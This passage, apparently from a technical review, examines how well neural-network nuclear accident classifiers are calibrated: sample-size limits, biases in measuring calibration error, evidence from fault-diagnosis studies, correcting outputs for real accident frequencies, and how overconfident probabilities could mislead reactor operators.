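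e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. For the 143 test runs in the SCOPE paper it comes to 2.1 per cent. (The clean sheet is hypothetical, as SCOPE's average accuracy on those runs was 95.2 per cent.) If the runs were spread evenly over the four families, each would have about 36, and no errors in 36 runs would still allow an error rate of 8 per cent for that family.

Showing that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 2,995 runs without an error, more than twice the number in NPPAD. With one error, it takes about 4,700. Making the claim separately for each accident type takes that many runs diagnosed as each type. 143 runs are therefore too few to tell whether a displayed probability of 99.9 per cent should be 98 per cent.

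The runs would have to differ in ways that affect the diagnosis, which is a bigger obstacle than computing time. Three thousand variations on a few break sizes at full power would satisfy the formula without covering many kinds of accident. Qi and colleagues needed just over an hour per NPPAD run, so 2,995 runs would take between four and five months on the same set-up, and less on several computers.

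### Why windows cannot stand in for runs

Windows from the same run are not independent tests, because the classifier tends to get them right or wrong together. If it mistakes one small SGTR for a LOCA, it may repeat the mistake in the next hundred windows, and those errors reveal only one accident that it can't recognise. At about 370 windows each, 143 runs give some 53,000 windows. If a developer treated these as independent and saw no errors, the formula would give an unjustified upper bound of 0.006 per cent on the error rate.

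A standard formula from survey statistics measures the loss. With n runs of m windows each, and a correlation ρ between the correctness of two windows from the same run, the windows carry as much information about average accuracy as

n·m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent cases. If ρ is 0.5, the 53,000 windows are worth about 285. If ρ is 1, they are worth 143. Reading the sensors every second instead of every ten seconds would multiply the windows by ten, but the effective number can never exceed n/ρ, which is 286 in the first case.

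A developer can still use all the windows if the uncertainty is estimated by run. One way is to use the bootstrap, in which a program draws 143 runs at random from the 143, allowing repeats, keeps each run's windows together, and recalculates the ECE. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form an interval. Drawing single windows instead would make the interval far too narrow. The SCOPE paper avoids this problem by reducing each run to a single score before setting its threshold for rejecting unknown accidents.

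### Errors that come from grouping

Sorting diagnoses into groups can make ECE too high or too low. It is too low when opposite gaps inside a group cancel. Suppose 50 runs have a confidence of 0.92 and 49 are right, while another 50 have a confidence of 0.98 and 46 are right. Each set is off by six points, but when they are grouped together, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the measured gap is zero.

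In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that, with unlimited data, grouping never raises the measured error. They also showed that for any choice of groups there are cases in which the measured error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They tested an image classifier with rescaled outputs on 25,000 ImageNet photographs. With 15 groups, its root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps more weight, seemed to be about 0.02, but they found with finer groups that it was at least twice that.

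Small groups have the reverse effect and inflate the measured error, because chance moves a group's accuracy up or down and the absolute value counts both as error. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has a confidence of 0.9 on each of ten runs, the expected gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.07 by chance alone. With 100 such runs, it is 0.024. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a million tests of a perfectly calibrated classifier, each with 200 cases and 15 groups of equal width, and the standard calculation consistently reported large errors. In an accident study with 143 runs, this upward bias is probably the greater problem.

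Roelofs and colleagues found that calibration estimates are less biased when the groups hold equal numbers of cases than when they have equal width. This matters for accident classifiers whose confidence is nearly always close to 1, because most equal-width groups would be almost empty. The best number of groups grows with the sample. Minderer and colleagues could use 100 groups because they had tens of thousands of images, but splitting 143 runs into 100 groups would leave one or two in each.

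Another remedy subtracts the error expected from chance. For the squared calibration error, the debiased estimate that Kumar and colleagues analysed is

Σ_m (n_m / n) · [(acc_m − conf_m)² − acc_m(1 − acc_m) / (n_m − 1)]

In the 100-run example, the sum is 0.0051 before the correction and 0.0022 after it, so chance could account for more than half of the apparent error. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of cases needed for a good estimate grows in proportion to the number of groups without this correction, but only in proportion to its square root with it. The correction does not account for gaps that cancel out within a group.

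Newer methods don't use groups. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort the cases by confidence and subtract each confidence from the outcome, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. They multiply each difference by its neighbour's and average the products. Chance errors in two neighbouring cases are independent, so they tend to cancel in the average, while a shared bias remains. On average the result never exceeds the true squared error, and it converges on that value with enough data. For 143 runs, however, their general guarantee only places the estimate within about 0.26 of its expected value (at 95 per cent confidence), which is too wide to detect an error of 0.005. The guarantee covers the worst case, and typical errors should be smaller. But Chatterjee and Barber also restate a proof that no estimator of ECE is reliable at any sample size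 unless something is known about how accuracy varies with confidence.

V-ECE, the method of Berta and colleagues, fits a correction to part of the test data and measures how much it improves predictions on the rest. If the classifier is already calibrated, there is nothing to correct. The estimate tends to be too low, because an imperfect correction misses some of the error. In a benchmark with known calibration errors, most two-class methods that fit and measure on the same cases overstated ECE in 69 to 98 per cent of trials, compared with 13 to 34 per cent for versions of V-ECE. V-ECE also handles more than two classes and can report overconfidence and underconfidence separately. But the smallest test set in the benchmark had 915 cases, so the accuracy of V-ECE with 143 runs is unknown. A developer with so few runs would do better to publish the counts behind each point, an interval, and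 the results of more than one method.

### Calibration as an accident unfolds

A single ECE over all the windows of a run mostly reflects the late ones, when the diagnosis is usually easier. If a classifier is overconfident by 30 percentage points in the first ten windows and perfectly calibrated in the other 360, the average gap is 0.008. That looks excellent, but the classifier's stated confidence is far too high while the crew is choosing a response.

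Reports should therefore give calibration at fixed times after the accident begins, for example at 10 and 30 seconds and at 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes. Each time uses one window per run, so the runs remain the unit of the test. For every accident type, the report should give the number of runs, the average confidence, the accuracy and an interval. The number of runs matters at late times because some simulations will have ended.

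NPPAD has too few early readings to fill the first entries in such a table. It has one reading every ten seconds, so a classifier with 30-step windows has no full window until 290 seconds into a run, or 270 seconds after the accident starts. With 90-step windows, the wait is almost 15 minutes. Testing the first seconds requires simulations with more frequent readings and a classifier that accepts short or partly filled windows. If a classifier gives no output that early, its developer should say when its first output appears. In a real plant, the crew may not know when the accident began, so it would help to repeat the table with time counted from the first alarm or the reactor shutdown.

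Checking calibration at fixed times still misses the moment when the confidence first reaches a level at which operators would act. Suppose that ten minutes into an accident, 100 runs show a confidence of 0.95, and 95 of the diagnoses are right. In 80 of these runs, the confidence reached 0.95 some minutes earlier, and 79 of the diagnoses are right. In the other 20, it has only just reached 0.95, and 16 are right. The classifier is calibrated at ten minutes, but a crew acting then on a confidence that had just reached 0.95 would be right only 80 per cent of the time. A developer can check for this by recording when the confidence first reaches that level in each run and comparing confidence with accuracy at those moments.

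## What tests on fault and accident classifiers have found

A search of preprints in October 2026 found no nuclear accident-diagnosis paper with an expected calibration error or a reliability diagram for each accident type. One may exist in a journal the search did not cover, but reporting these measures seems to be rare. Nuclear studies report accuracy instead, such as SCOPE's average of 95.2 per cent.

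Studies have measured calibration errors for a nuclear classifier built for a different task, for classifiers tested on motors, gearboxes and bearings on test rigs, and for classifiers tested on a simulated chemical plant. Most of these measurements used test data that closely resembled the training data, or data from machines running at a new speed or load.

### A classifier tested on a real reactor

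*Data-Driven Prediction and Uncertainty Quantification of PWR Crud-Induced Power Shift* (Furlong, Alsafadi and colleagues, 2024) studied Unit 1 of the Catawba Nuclear Station in the United States. Corrosion products and boron can build up on the fuel rods of a pressurised water reactor. The boron absorbs neutrons and lowers the power nearby, which changes how power is distributed along the height of the core. The paper's classifier estimates the probability that this has happened to a given fuel assembly (a bundle of rods) at a given time. It predicts a slowly developing condition of the core rather than an accident type, and is meant for engineers who plan where to load fuel. Detectors inside the core recorded which assemblies were affected, so the study had data on real outcomes, which accident classifiers almost never have.

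The data cover 2,352 cases (49 assembly positions at 24 times in each of two operating cycles), of which 15.2 per cent were affected. The network outputs a single probability from the sigmoid function, the two-class counterpart of softmax. Furlong and colleagues trained five versions, tested each on cases left out of its training, and combined the results. The accuracy was 92.3 per cent.

Most points on the reliability diagram lay fairly close to the diagonal. More assemblies were affected than the network predicted where it gave low probabilities, and fewer than it predicted in most of the groups above about 0.6. Furlong and colleagues call the low end underconfident because the predicted probability of a power shift was too low there. By the definition of confidence used for accident types, both ends were overconfident. For example, if a network gives assemblies a 0.2 probability of being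 affected and 30 per cent of them are, its confidence in "not affected" is 80 per cent, but it is right 70 per cent of the time.

Furlong and colleagues then tried Monte Carlo dropout. Ordinary dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training to reduce overfitting, and Monte Carlo dropout continues to do so when the trained network is in use. They ran each case through the network 50 times, with a tenth of the units off on each pass, and averaged the 50 probabilities. The averages were closer to the diagonal than the plain network's outputs in eight of ten groups. Accuracy stayed the same, and the Brier score (the two-outcome version, from 0 to 1) improved from 0.054 to 0.052.

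The gain of 0.002 is small. For comparison, a program that gave every assembly a probability of 15.2 per cent would score 0.129. Furlong and colleagues give no interval for the gain, and they chose the dropout rate partly for its calibration, although on separate cases.

They also classed a prediction as certain if the two averaged probabilities differed by more than 0.4, which with two classes means a confidence above 0.7, and as uncertain otherwise. Of the wrong predictions, 63.5 per cent were uncertain and the other 36.5 per cent were certain. According to the paper's text, 94.7 per cent of correct predictions were certain. The printed formula for that figure instead gives the share of certain predictions that were correct, which fits the paper's other numbers better. If the formula is right, about one in 19 certain predictions was wrong. Confident errors also occur outside reactors. In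 *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a space launcher, false alarms had an average confidence of about 0.85 even after correction.

One of the errors at Catawba shows how the error count depends on the cutoff used to label assemblies. The network gave an assembly a 0.86 probability of being affected. This counted as a mistake because the assembly's measured index was between 9.5 and 10, and only assemblies above 10 were labeled as affected.

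The test was also easier than forecasting for a new cycle. Furlong and colleagues shuffled the cases before dividing them, so the training data could include the same assembly at the time steps just before and after a test case. All the affected cases came from one cycle. Furlong and colleagues also ran one of the networks on a third cycle that was not in its training data, and it raised only four false alarms, or 0.48 per cent of its predictions. But no assembly was affected in that cycle, so this run could not test the probabilities given to affected assemblies.

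### Machines under familiar conditions

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions*, measured ECE on a motor and a gearbox, each with a healthy state and three faults. They trained a small network on the motor at loads from 0 to 30 newton metres (Nm) and another on the gearbox at loads from 0 to 15 Nm. The table gives results for the networks as trained, averaged over ten trials, at a familiar load and a changed load. The familiar load was well inside the training range (15 Nm for the motor and 5 Nm for the gearbox), and the changed load was on or beyond its upper edge (40 Nm for the motor and 15 Nm for the gearbox).

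| Machine and fault | Accuracy, familiar load | ECE, familiar load | Accuracy, changed load | ECE, changed load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motor, unbalanced voltage | 100% | 0.000 | 37.1% | 0.545 |
| Motor, off-centre rotor | 100% | 0.000 | 84.3% | 0.085 |
| Gearbox, worn gear | 99.6% | 0.008 | 70.0% | 0.053 |
| Gearbox, broken tooth | 94.1% | 0.028 | 74.7% | 0.048 |
| Gearbox, cracked tooth | 100% | 0.002 | 74.6% | 0.056 |

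At the familiar loads the calibration was close to perfect, but this is easy to achieve when a network makes no errors, because its confidence only has to stay near 100 per cent. The windows were also very similar, since each lasted 80 milliseconds and shared 98 per cent of its readings with the next. Liu and colleagues avoided the worst form of leakage by separating the training and test recordings before cutting them into windows, but both sets came from the same machine on the same rig. An ECE of 0.000 here is therefore comparable to a result from testing an accident classifier on more runs from the simulator that produced its training data.

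Hayat, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *A process-guided uncertainty-aware deep learning framework*, found a somewhat larger calibration error on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have long used to compare fault-diagnosis methods. Their network identified the correct fault 93.6 per cent of the time and had an ECE of 0.037. They measured that ECE after temperature scaling, so the network's raw softmax outputs may have been worse calibrated.

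Calibration error can be large even under the conditions a classifier was trained on. Forest and Fink (2023), in *Calibrated Adaptive Teacher for Domain Adaptive Intelligent Fault Diagnosis*, trained networks to recognise damaged bearings from the current drawn by a motor. One network, which they had adapted to work at a second speed as well, was overconfident at the original speed, with an ECE of 0.213. The adaptation may have contributed to this, so the figure can't be generalised to classifiers that haven't been adapted.

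### A new speed or load

When the motor's load rose to 40 Nm, the network that had been perfect at 15 Nm recognised only 37 per cent of the unbalanced-voltage cases, and its ECE was 0.545. If it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 92 per cent, so an operator would have seen nearly certain diagnoses that were wrong almost two times in three.

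The mix of healthy and faulty windows changed along with the load. Each test ran through three loads in turn, and the fault appeared halfway through, so the last part, at the familiar load of 15 Nm, contained only faulty windows. The part at 40 Nm also contained healthy windows, and Liu and colleagues note that healthy and faulty motors gave similar signals. A network that mistook healthy windows for faulty ones at every load would still have scored perfectly at 15 Nm. Some of the jump from 0.000 to 0.545 may therefore reflect a harder mix of cases.

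Forest and Fink's measurements separate the causes better. Their data come from Paderborn University and cover four operating conditions. Three of these differ from the first in one respect each: speed, load or the sideways force on the bearing. Forest and Fink trained a network under one condition and tested it under another, for all 12 combinations. These are the results with no adaptation, averaged over five training runs:

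| Change after training | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Load from 0.7 to 0.1 Nm | 78.2% | 0.174 | 96% |
| Force from 1,000 to 400 newtons | 30.3% | 0.624 | 93% |
| Speed from 1,500 to 900 rpm | 15.2% | 0.789 | 94% |
| Average of all 12 changes | 33.8% | 0.582 | 92% |

The last column again estimates confidence by adding accuracy and ECE, which assumes that the network was overconfident at every level. Forest and Fink do attribute the poor calibration mainly to overconfidence. Across the 12 changes, accuracy ranged from 14 to 78 per cent, while the implied confidence stayed between 89 and 96 per cent. The confidence was therefore almost no guide to whether the network still worked under the new condition or had failed completely.

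The low accuracy is partly due to how the task defines its classes. The 13 classes correspond to particular bearings, and three of them have identical descriptions in the list of damage, so the network had to tell apart bearings that an engineer might reasonably put in one class. Confusing these would be harmless in a factory, but it would still be an error made with high confidence. Such confusions also can't explain why accuracy fell much further when the speed changed than when the load did.

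The gearbox behaved differently. At 15 Nm, accuracy on the worn-gear test fell to 70 per cent, but the ECE was only 0.053. The average confidence must therefore have been between about 65 and 75 per cent, which means that the network became less confident roughly in step with its errors. (15 Nm was the highest load in training, so this was a milder change than the motor's.)

The direction of the error can also change with load. For the worn gear, the ECEs at the three loads average 0.069, but the ECE for the whole test is 0.048. With the same confidence groups, the combined figure can be lower only if errors in opposite directions cancelled. The network was therefore overconfident at one load and underconfident at another in at least some groups.

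Liu and colleagues also compared methods that keep adjusting a network to new data during use. Their own method raised accuracy on the unbalanced-voltage test at 40 Nm from 37 to 72 per cent and cut the ECE from 0.545 to 0.228, which is still a very large error. Other results were mixed. With the gearbox at 20 Nm, Tri-Training, in which classifiers label new data for one another, raised accuracy from 73.5 to 88.2 per cent but also raised the ECE from 0.145 to 0.207. Only 11.8 per cent of the diagnoses were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.118 of the 0.207, and the rest must come from underconfidence.

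For a nuclear classifier trained only on runs that began at full power, as in NPPAD, the closest equivalent to a new load is an accident that begins at reduced power. The size of the errors on bearings doesn't predict the size of the errors on reactors, because a change of speed alters the whole frequency pattern of a bearing's signal, while a reactor's temperatures and pressures respond in other ways. But the test is easy to repeat with a simulator that can start at several power levels.

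### Noisy or drifting sensors

There is much less evidence on sensor faults. Hayat and colleagues designed their network to give less weight to unreliable sensors, and its ECE was 0.037, against 0.040 for the same network without this feature. They compared two networks rather than results with clean and noisy sensor data, so the difference doesn't measure how much noise widens the gap between confidence and accuracy.

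A simple model gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose that a classifier must distinguish an SGTR from a LOCA using one reading, x. The reading averages +1 in an SGTR and −1 in a LOCA, it varies around those averages in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the two accidents are equally common. The correct difference between the two logits is then

z_SGTR − z_LOCA = 2x/σ²

If the noise in the training data has σ = 0.5, a well-trained classifier computes a logit difference of 8x for a reading x. At x = 0.5 the difference is 4, and the display shows "SGTR, 98.2 per cent", which is the correct probability. If the noise in the plant is twice as large (σ = 1), the correct difference at that reading is 1 and the true probability is 73.1 per cent, but the display still shows 98.2 per cent. Over all readings, accuracy falls from 97.7 to 84.1 per cent, while average confidence falls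 only from 97.7 to 95.8 per cent.

Drift makes the classifier overconfident when it names an SGTR and underconfident when it names a LOCA. If the sensor reads 0.5 too high and the noise is unchanged, the logit difference is always 4 too high. The classifier then gives an SGTR a probability of 98.2 per cent when the true value is 0, which favours neither accident. With this drift, it is right 86 per cent of the time when it names an SGTR and 99.8 per cent of the time when it names a LOCA.

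A real classifier takes in dozens of quantities, so a fault in one sensor may do less harm than this, or more if the network relies heavily on that sensor. Developers can test this without running new simulations by adding noise or a fixed offset to the readings in the held-out runs, one sensor at a time, and redrawing the reliability diagrams for each accident type.

### Severities outside the training range

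Published calibration errors for faults milder or more severe than those in training are even harder to find. The tests on motors, gearboxes and bearings changed the operating conditions but not the faults. Forest and Fink's classes include different severities of damage, but the training data included all of them.

In the one-reading model, suppose that small breaks move the reading only half as far, to averages of +0.5 and −0.5, and that σ is still 0.5. The correct logit difference is then 4x, but a classifier trained on larger breaks uses 8x. When it displays 98.2 per cent, the true probability is 88.1 per cent. Its average confidence on small breaks is about 92 per cent, but its accuracy is 84 per cent. On breaks twice as large as those in training, the classifier is underconfident, and when it displays 88.1 per cent, the true probability is 98.2 per cent.

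Small breaks would then be more dangerous, because the classifier would be overconfident about the accidents with the faintest signs. In this model, however, the logits keep rising linearly outside the training range. A deep network's logits there depend on weights that no training example has tested, so the network might misclassify a large break with high confidence.

A developer could test this on NPPAD by training a classifier on mid-sized breaks and reporting ECE separately for the smallest and largest breaks. Each held-out run would still belong to one of the classifier's accident types, unlike in tests that withhold a whole accident type.

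## Accident frequencies in the training data and in the plant

A classifier can give wrong probabilities in a plant even if every real accident produces exactly the readings that the simulator predicts. For the identical training windows in the earlier example, a well-trained network outputs 0.70 for LOCA, 0.20 for SGTR and 0.10 for MSLB. If the designers had simulated twice as many SGTRs without changing the accidents themselves, every 100 of these windows would become 120, with 40 from SGTRs, and the network would output 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08.

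Held-out runs don't expose this problem, because they come from the same collection as the training runs and have the same mix of accident types. Each version of the network would be calibrated on its own test runs, but they can't both be calibrated for the same plant.

As in NPPAD, the mix of accident types usually reflects the design of the simulations. The data set in Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, has 930 LOCA windows, 465 SGTR windows and 1,116 MSLB windows, or shares of 0.370, 0.185 and 0.444. The LOCAs cover five break sizes in three coolant loops and two locations (30 runs), the SGTRs cover five sizes in three loops (15 runs), and the MSLBs cover six sizes in three loops and two locations (36 runs). At 31 windows per run, these runs give the published totals. SGTRs are the rarest type mainly because the designers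 varied the location of the other two breaks. *Detection of Untrained Class for Accident Diagnosis Model*, which the same group published earlier that year, lists the same accidents but has 558 LOCA, 279 SGTR and 744 MSLB windows, so the MSLB share is 0.471.

### The correction from Bayes' rule

Write t_k for the share of type k in the training data, s_k for its share in the plant, and f_k(x) for how likely the readings x are in an accident of type k. By Bayes' rule, a network that has learned its training data perfectly outputs

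p_k = t_k f_k(x) / Σ_j t_j f_j(x)

The right probability in the plant, q_k, has the same form with s in place of t. The first formula makes f_k(x) proportional to p_k/t_k, and substituting this into the second gives

q_k = (s_k/t_k) p_k / Σ_j (s_j/t_j) p_j

The correction needs no retraining. It multiplies each softmax output by the ratio of that accident type's share of accidents in the plant to its share of the training data, then divides each result by the total so that they sum to one.

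Suppose a classifier trained on the 2,511 windows gives the outputs from the worked example, and the plant shares are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. These shares are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Accident type | Output | Training share | Invented plant share | Output × plant share / training share | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOCA | 0.867 | 0.370 | 0.2 | 0.468 | 0.51 |
| SGTR | 0.117 | 0.185 | 0.7 | 0.442 | 0.48 |
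| MSLB | 0.016 | 0.444 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

A display that showed "LOCA, 87 per cent" should have shown something close to a tie between a LOCA and an SGTR.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, tested the correction on small neural networks trained with equal numbers of two classes. Correcting with the true shares raised accuracy from 90.1 to 94.0 per cent on artificial data in which one class made up 10 per cent of the new cases, and from 67.4 to 78.3 per cent on medical records of diabetes in which one class made up 20 per cent. They did not measure calibration, but the higher accuracy means that the corrected probabilities ranked the correct class first more often.

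*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) points out that the training share in the formula has to be the share that the outputs reflect. If a developer weights the loss so that all three types count equally, the outputs reflect shares of one third each, regardless of how many windows each type has. An unweighted loss averages over windows, so a type with longer runs gets a larger share than its fraction of the runs.

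The correction works only if the outputs are also calibrated on simulated runs. If overfitting had tripled the logits to 12, 6 and 0, correcting for the invented plant shares would lower the LOCA probability only from 0.998 to about 0.983.

### When an accident type looks different in the plant

The derivation assumes that each accident type looks the same in both settings, so that f_k(x) doesn't change. Only the ratios between the f_k(x) of different types have to stay the same, because any factor common to all of them cancels. Sensor noise, sensor drift, and a different mix of severities or locations within a type break the assumption.

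*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* treats each class as a mixture of subclasses whose proportions can change separately. An accident classifier could have separate outputs for small and medium LOCAs, or for steam line breaks inside and outside the containment. The developer would correct each output using that subclass's proportion, then add up the results for each accident type. This corrects for changes in the proportions of the simulated cases, but it can't account for break sizes that nobody simulated.

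### Using official accident frequencies

The United States publishes estimates of how often such accidents begin, which risk analysts call initiating-event frequencies. The estimates below are for pressurised water reactors and come from *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021), an Idaho National Laboratory report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC uses such estimates in its own risk models, according to the laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates*. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) updates the event rates.

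| Initiating event | Events recorded by 2020 | Mean frequency per 10,000 years of reactor operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small LOCA (0.5 to 2 inches) | 0 | 3.1 |
| Medium LOCA (2 to 6 inches) | 0 | 1.3 |
| SGTR | 3 | 17.8 |
| Steam line break inside containment | 0 | 2.6 |
| Steam line break outside containment | 10 | 53.5 |

Two of the three accident types match the simulated ones fairly well. The simulated LOCAs have openings of 15 to 35 square centimetres. This range includes both small and medium LOCAs, because the boundary between them is a pipe 2 inches across, which has an opening of about 20 square centimetres. Small and medium LOCAs together have a frequency of 4.4 per 10,000 years, about a quarter of the SGTR frequency, whereas in the training data LOCAs are twice as common as SGTRs.

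If the accident is known to be one of these two, the uncorrected outputs give the LOCA a probability of 0.88 and the SGTR 0.12. With the official frequencies, these become 0.48 and 0.52, which changes the diagnosis from LOCA to SGTR.

The steam line categories are a poor match for the simulated accidents because they include any break at least an inch across (about 5 square centimetres), whereas the smallest simulated MSLB is 500 square centimetres. The official frequency is therefore too high for the accident that the classifier has learned to recognise. Using it anyway gives plant shares of 0.056 for a LOCA, 0.227 for an SGTR and 0.716 for a steam line break, and corrected probabilities of 0.44, 0.48 and 0.09. The SGTR remains the most probable whether steam line breaks are left out or counted in full.

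The mix of simulated accidents within each type also does not match the official figures. Small breaks account for about 70 per cent of the combined LOCA frequency but only two of the five simulated sizes. Steam line breaks outside the containment are about 21 times as frequent as those inside, but the simulations include equal numbers of each.

### Frequencies with few accidents behind them

No LOCA of these sizes appears in the US operating record up to 2020. Ma and colleagues started from frequencies that a panel of experts had estimated, then lowered them because 1,097 further years of reactor operation had passed without a LOCA. This cut the estimate for small LOCAs from 20 to 3.1 per 10,000 years. The SGTR estimate is based on slightly more data, with three events in 1,962 years of operation.

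The uncertainty is large enough to change the diagnosis. The table corrects the same outputs, for a LOCA and an SGTR only, with different figures from the report:

| Frequencies used | LOCA | SGTR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean estimates | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Small LOCA at the 5th percentile | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Small LOCA at the 95th percentile | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Experts' estimates alone, for both accidents | 0.69 | 0.31 |

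A developer who shows a corrected probability should therefore show this range too. A single "52 per cent" would hide how much the result depends on a frequency estimated for accidents that haven't happened. The figures are also industry-wide averages, and a plant with ageing steam generator tubes may differ from them.

### Frequencies after a reactor trip

The annual frequency of an accident is not quite what the correction needs. An operator consults the classifier after something has started the diagnosis, such as an alarm or a reactor trip (an automatic shutdown). The right share for each type is its share among the cases that reach this point:

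s_k ∝ (frequency of type k) × P(the diagnosis starts | type k)

If every LOCA and SGTR trips the reactor, counting only accidents that cause a trip doesn't change their ratio. But many small steam line breaks might not trip it, so their share among trips would be lower than their share in the annual figures. Most trips also have more ordinary causes than these three accidents. The corrected 0.48 is therefore the probability of a LOCA given that one of the listed accidents is under way, not the probability given a trip.

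The plant shares and the training data must start from the same event. Kim and colleagues' simulations all start from a reactor trip, so the plant shares used with their classifier must start from the trip too. Suppose instead that the shares started from an alarm for radioactivity in the secondary loop, which sounds in 90 per cent of SGTRs and 1 per cent of LOCAs (both figures are invented). SGTRs outnumber LOCAs by about 4 to 1 in the official frequencies and by about 360 to 1 among cases with the alarm. The classifier already takes secondary radioactivity as an input, so using the ratio of 360 to 1 would count the same evidence twice, unless the training data also contained only cases in which the alarm had sounded.

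### Should every accident type have an equal share?

One alternative is to give every accident type the same share. For the outputs in the worked example, the probabilities are then 0.78 for a LOCA, 0.21 for an SGTR and 0.01 for an MSLB.

The main argument for equal shares is safety. Ma and colleagues put LOCAs larger than 6 inches at 0.06 per 10,000 years, about 300 times rarer than SGTRs. After a correction with these figures, the classifier would rank a large LOCA above an SGTR only if the readings were more than about 300 times as likely under the large LOCA. A designer may not want to set such a high threshold for a severe accident, particularly when its estimated frequency is so uncertain. Equal shares also keep the output independent of disputed frequencies, so that it reflects only how well the readings fit each accident.

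Saerens and colleagues mention the min-max criterion, a more formal way to avoid estimating frequencies. It protects against the least favourable mix of accidents by using the accident shares under which the best possible classifier would do worst. These shares need not be equal.

Severity belongs in the decision rule, which can weigh the harm of missing each accident against its probability. If the probability is raised because an accident is severe, it no longer shows how likely the accident is, and a decision rule that includes harm will count the severity twice. Giving each accident type an equal share also assumes that all the types are equally frequent, and the resulting frequencies depend on how the types are divided. With LOCA, SGTR and MSLB on the list, a LOCA has a share of one third. Splitting it into hot-leg and cold-leg breaks, as NPPAD does, raises the combined share to one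 half.

The reply is convincing for any number that a display presents as a probability, but it isn't a reason to avoid balanced training data. A network needs many examples of a rare accident to learn to recognise it, and the developer can train on equal shares of each accident type and correct the outputs afterwards. The display can better address the safety argument by showing a severe accident whenever its corrected probability exceeds a low threshold, even if another accident is far more likely.

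### Estimating the shares from new cases

Saerens and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate the plant shares when nobody knows them, using new cases without labels. It begins with the training shares and repeats two steps:

1. Correct the outputs for every new case with the current estimate of the shares.
2. Average the corrected outputs over all the new cases, and use the averages as the new shares.

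The process stops when the shares no longer change. It is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, and each round makes the new data more probable under the estimated shares. For two classes, *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) proves that the method would find the true shares if it had the complete distribution of new cases and exact probabilities.

The method worked well in the original tests. On the artificial data with a true share of 10 per cent, it estimated the share at 14.7 per cent and raised accuracy to 93.6 per cent, close to the 94.0 per cent achieved with the true share. With only 100 new cases and a true share of 20 per cent, its estimates averaged 22.7 per cent.

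According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), the method is only sure to converge on the true shares if the classifier is completely calibrated, and weaker forms of calibration aren't enough. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that the method could do harm when the classifier's outputs were systematically too high for some classes. Part of the remedy is to use the classifier's average output for each class, on data like the training data, as the training share instead of the proportion of labels. The method then leaves the shares unchanged when the mix of classes hasn't changed.

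The method has a more basic problem in a control room, where there is only one accident to estimate the shares from. The probability of a single set of readings, Σ_k s_k f_k(x), is highest when the type that fits best has a share of 1 and the others have 0. In the worked example, starting from the training shares above, the method gives a LOCA a probability of 0.867 after one round, 0.965 after two and 0.990 after three, and continues towards 1. This happens because each round uses the same readings to revise the shares, then uses the revised shares to reinterpret those readings.

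Adding more windows from the same run doesn't help, because they all come from one accident. At best, the method would estimate that every window belongs to the same type, which only repeats the diagnosis. Pooling accidents from many plants would be sounder, but Ma and colleagues count only 13 SGTRs and steam line breaks at US pressurised water reactors between 1988 and 2020, and no LOCAs. The method could work for common faults that produce hundreds of cases, but for these accidents a developer has to rely on frequency estimates from other sources.

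## How a wrong probability can mislead operators

A crew that sees "LOCA, 98 per cent" must decide whether to act on the diagnosis or look for more evidence first. The choice matters because a LOCA and an SGTR require different steps.

### From diagnosis to procedure

In a LOCA, the crew's main task is to replace the lost water, so the emergency pumps have to keep running. In an SGTR, the crew finds and closes off the damaged steam generator, cools the primary loop through the others, and lowers the primary pressure towards that of the damaged one. It then stops the emergency pumps, which would otherwise keep forcing primary water through the broken tube.

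If a crew treats an SGTR as a LOCA and leaves the pumps running, the damaged steam generator can fill with water and release radioactive material through its relief valves. If the crew treats a LOCA as an SGTR and stops the pumps too early, the core may lose its cooling. Reddy, Gursel and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Human Error Detection*, warn that failing to identify an incident leads directly to the wrong countermeasures.

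Each event-based procedure gives steps for one particular accident, so a crew needs a diagnosis to choose the right one. The crew can follow function-based procedures without a diagnosis, by checking whether the plant's essential safety functions still work, such as cooling the core and keeping the containment closed, and restoring any that are failing.

*A long-term dependable and reliable method for reactor accident prognosis* (2024) describes both kinds for the HPR1000, a Chinese pressurised water reactor. The reactor's "optimal recovery" procedures cover clearly identifiable accidents, such as a break more than 34.5 centimetres across. Its "functional recovery" procedures cover accidents that the crew can't diagnose precisely or that don't fit the first set, such as breaks between 2.5 and 34.5 centimetres. The LOCAs that Kim and colleagues simulated have breaks equivalent to round holes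 about 4.4 to 6.7 centimetres across, so under this scheme operators would use the functional recovery procedures even if the diagnosis were certain.

The displayed percentage can influence which kind of procedure a crew uses. A crew that sees "SGTR, 55 per cent" has reason to keep investigating or to rely on function-based procedures, which are designed for uncertain cases. At 98 per cent, it has reason to start the steps for a ruptured tube. An overconfident classifier can therefore lead a crew away from function-based procedures when the accident type is still uncertain.

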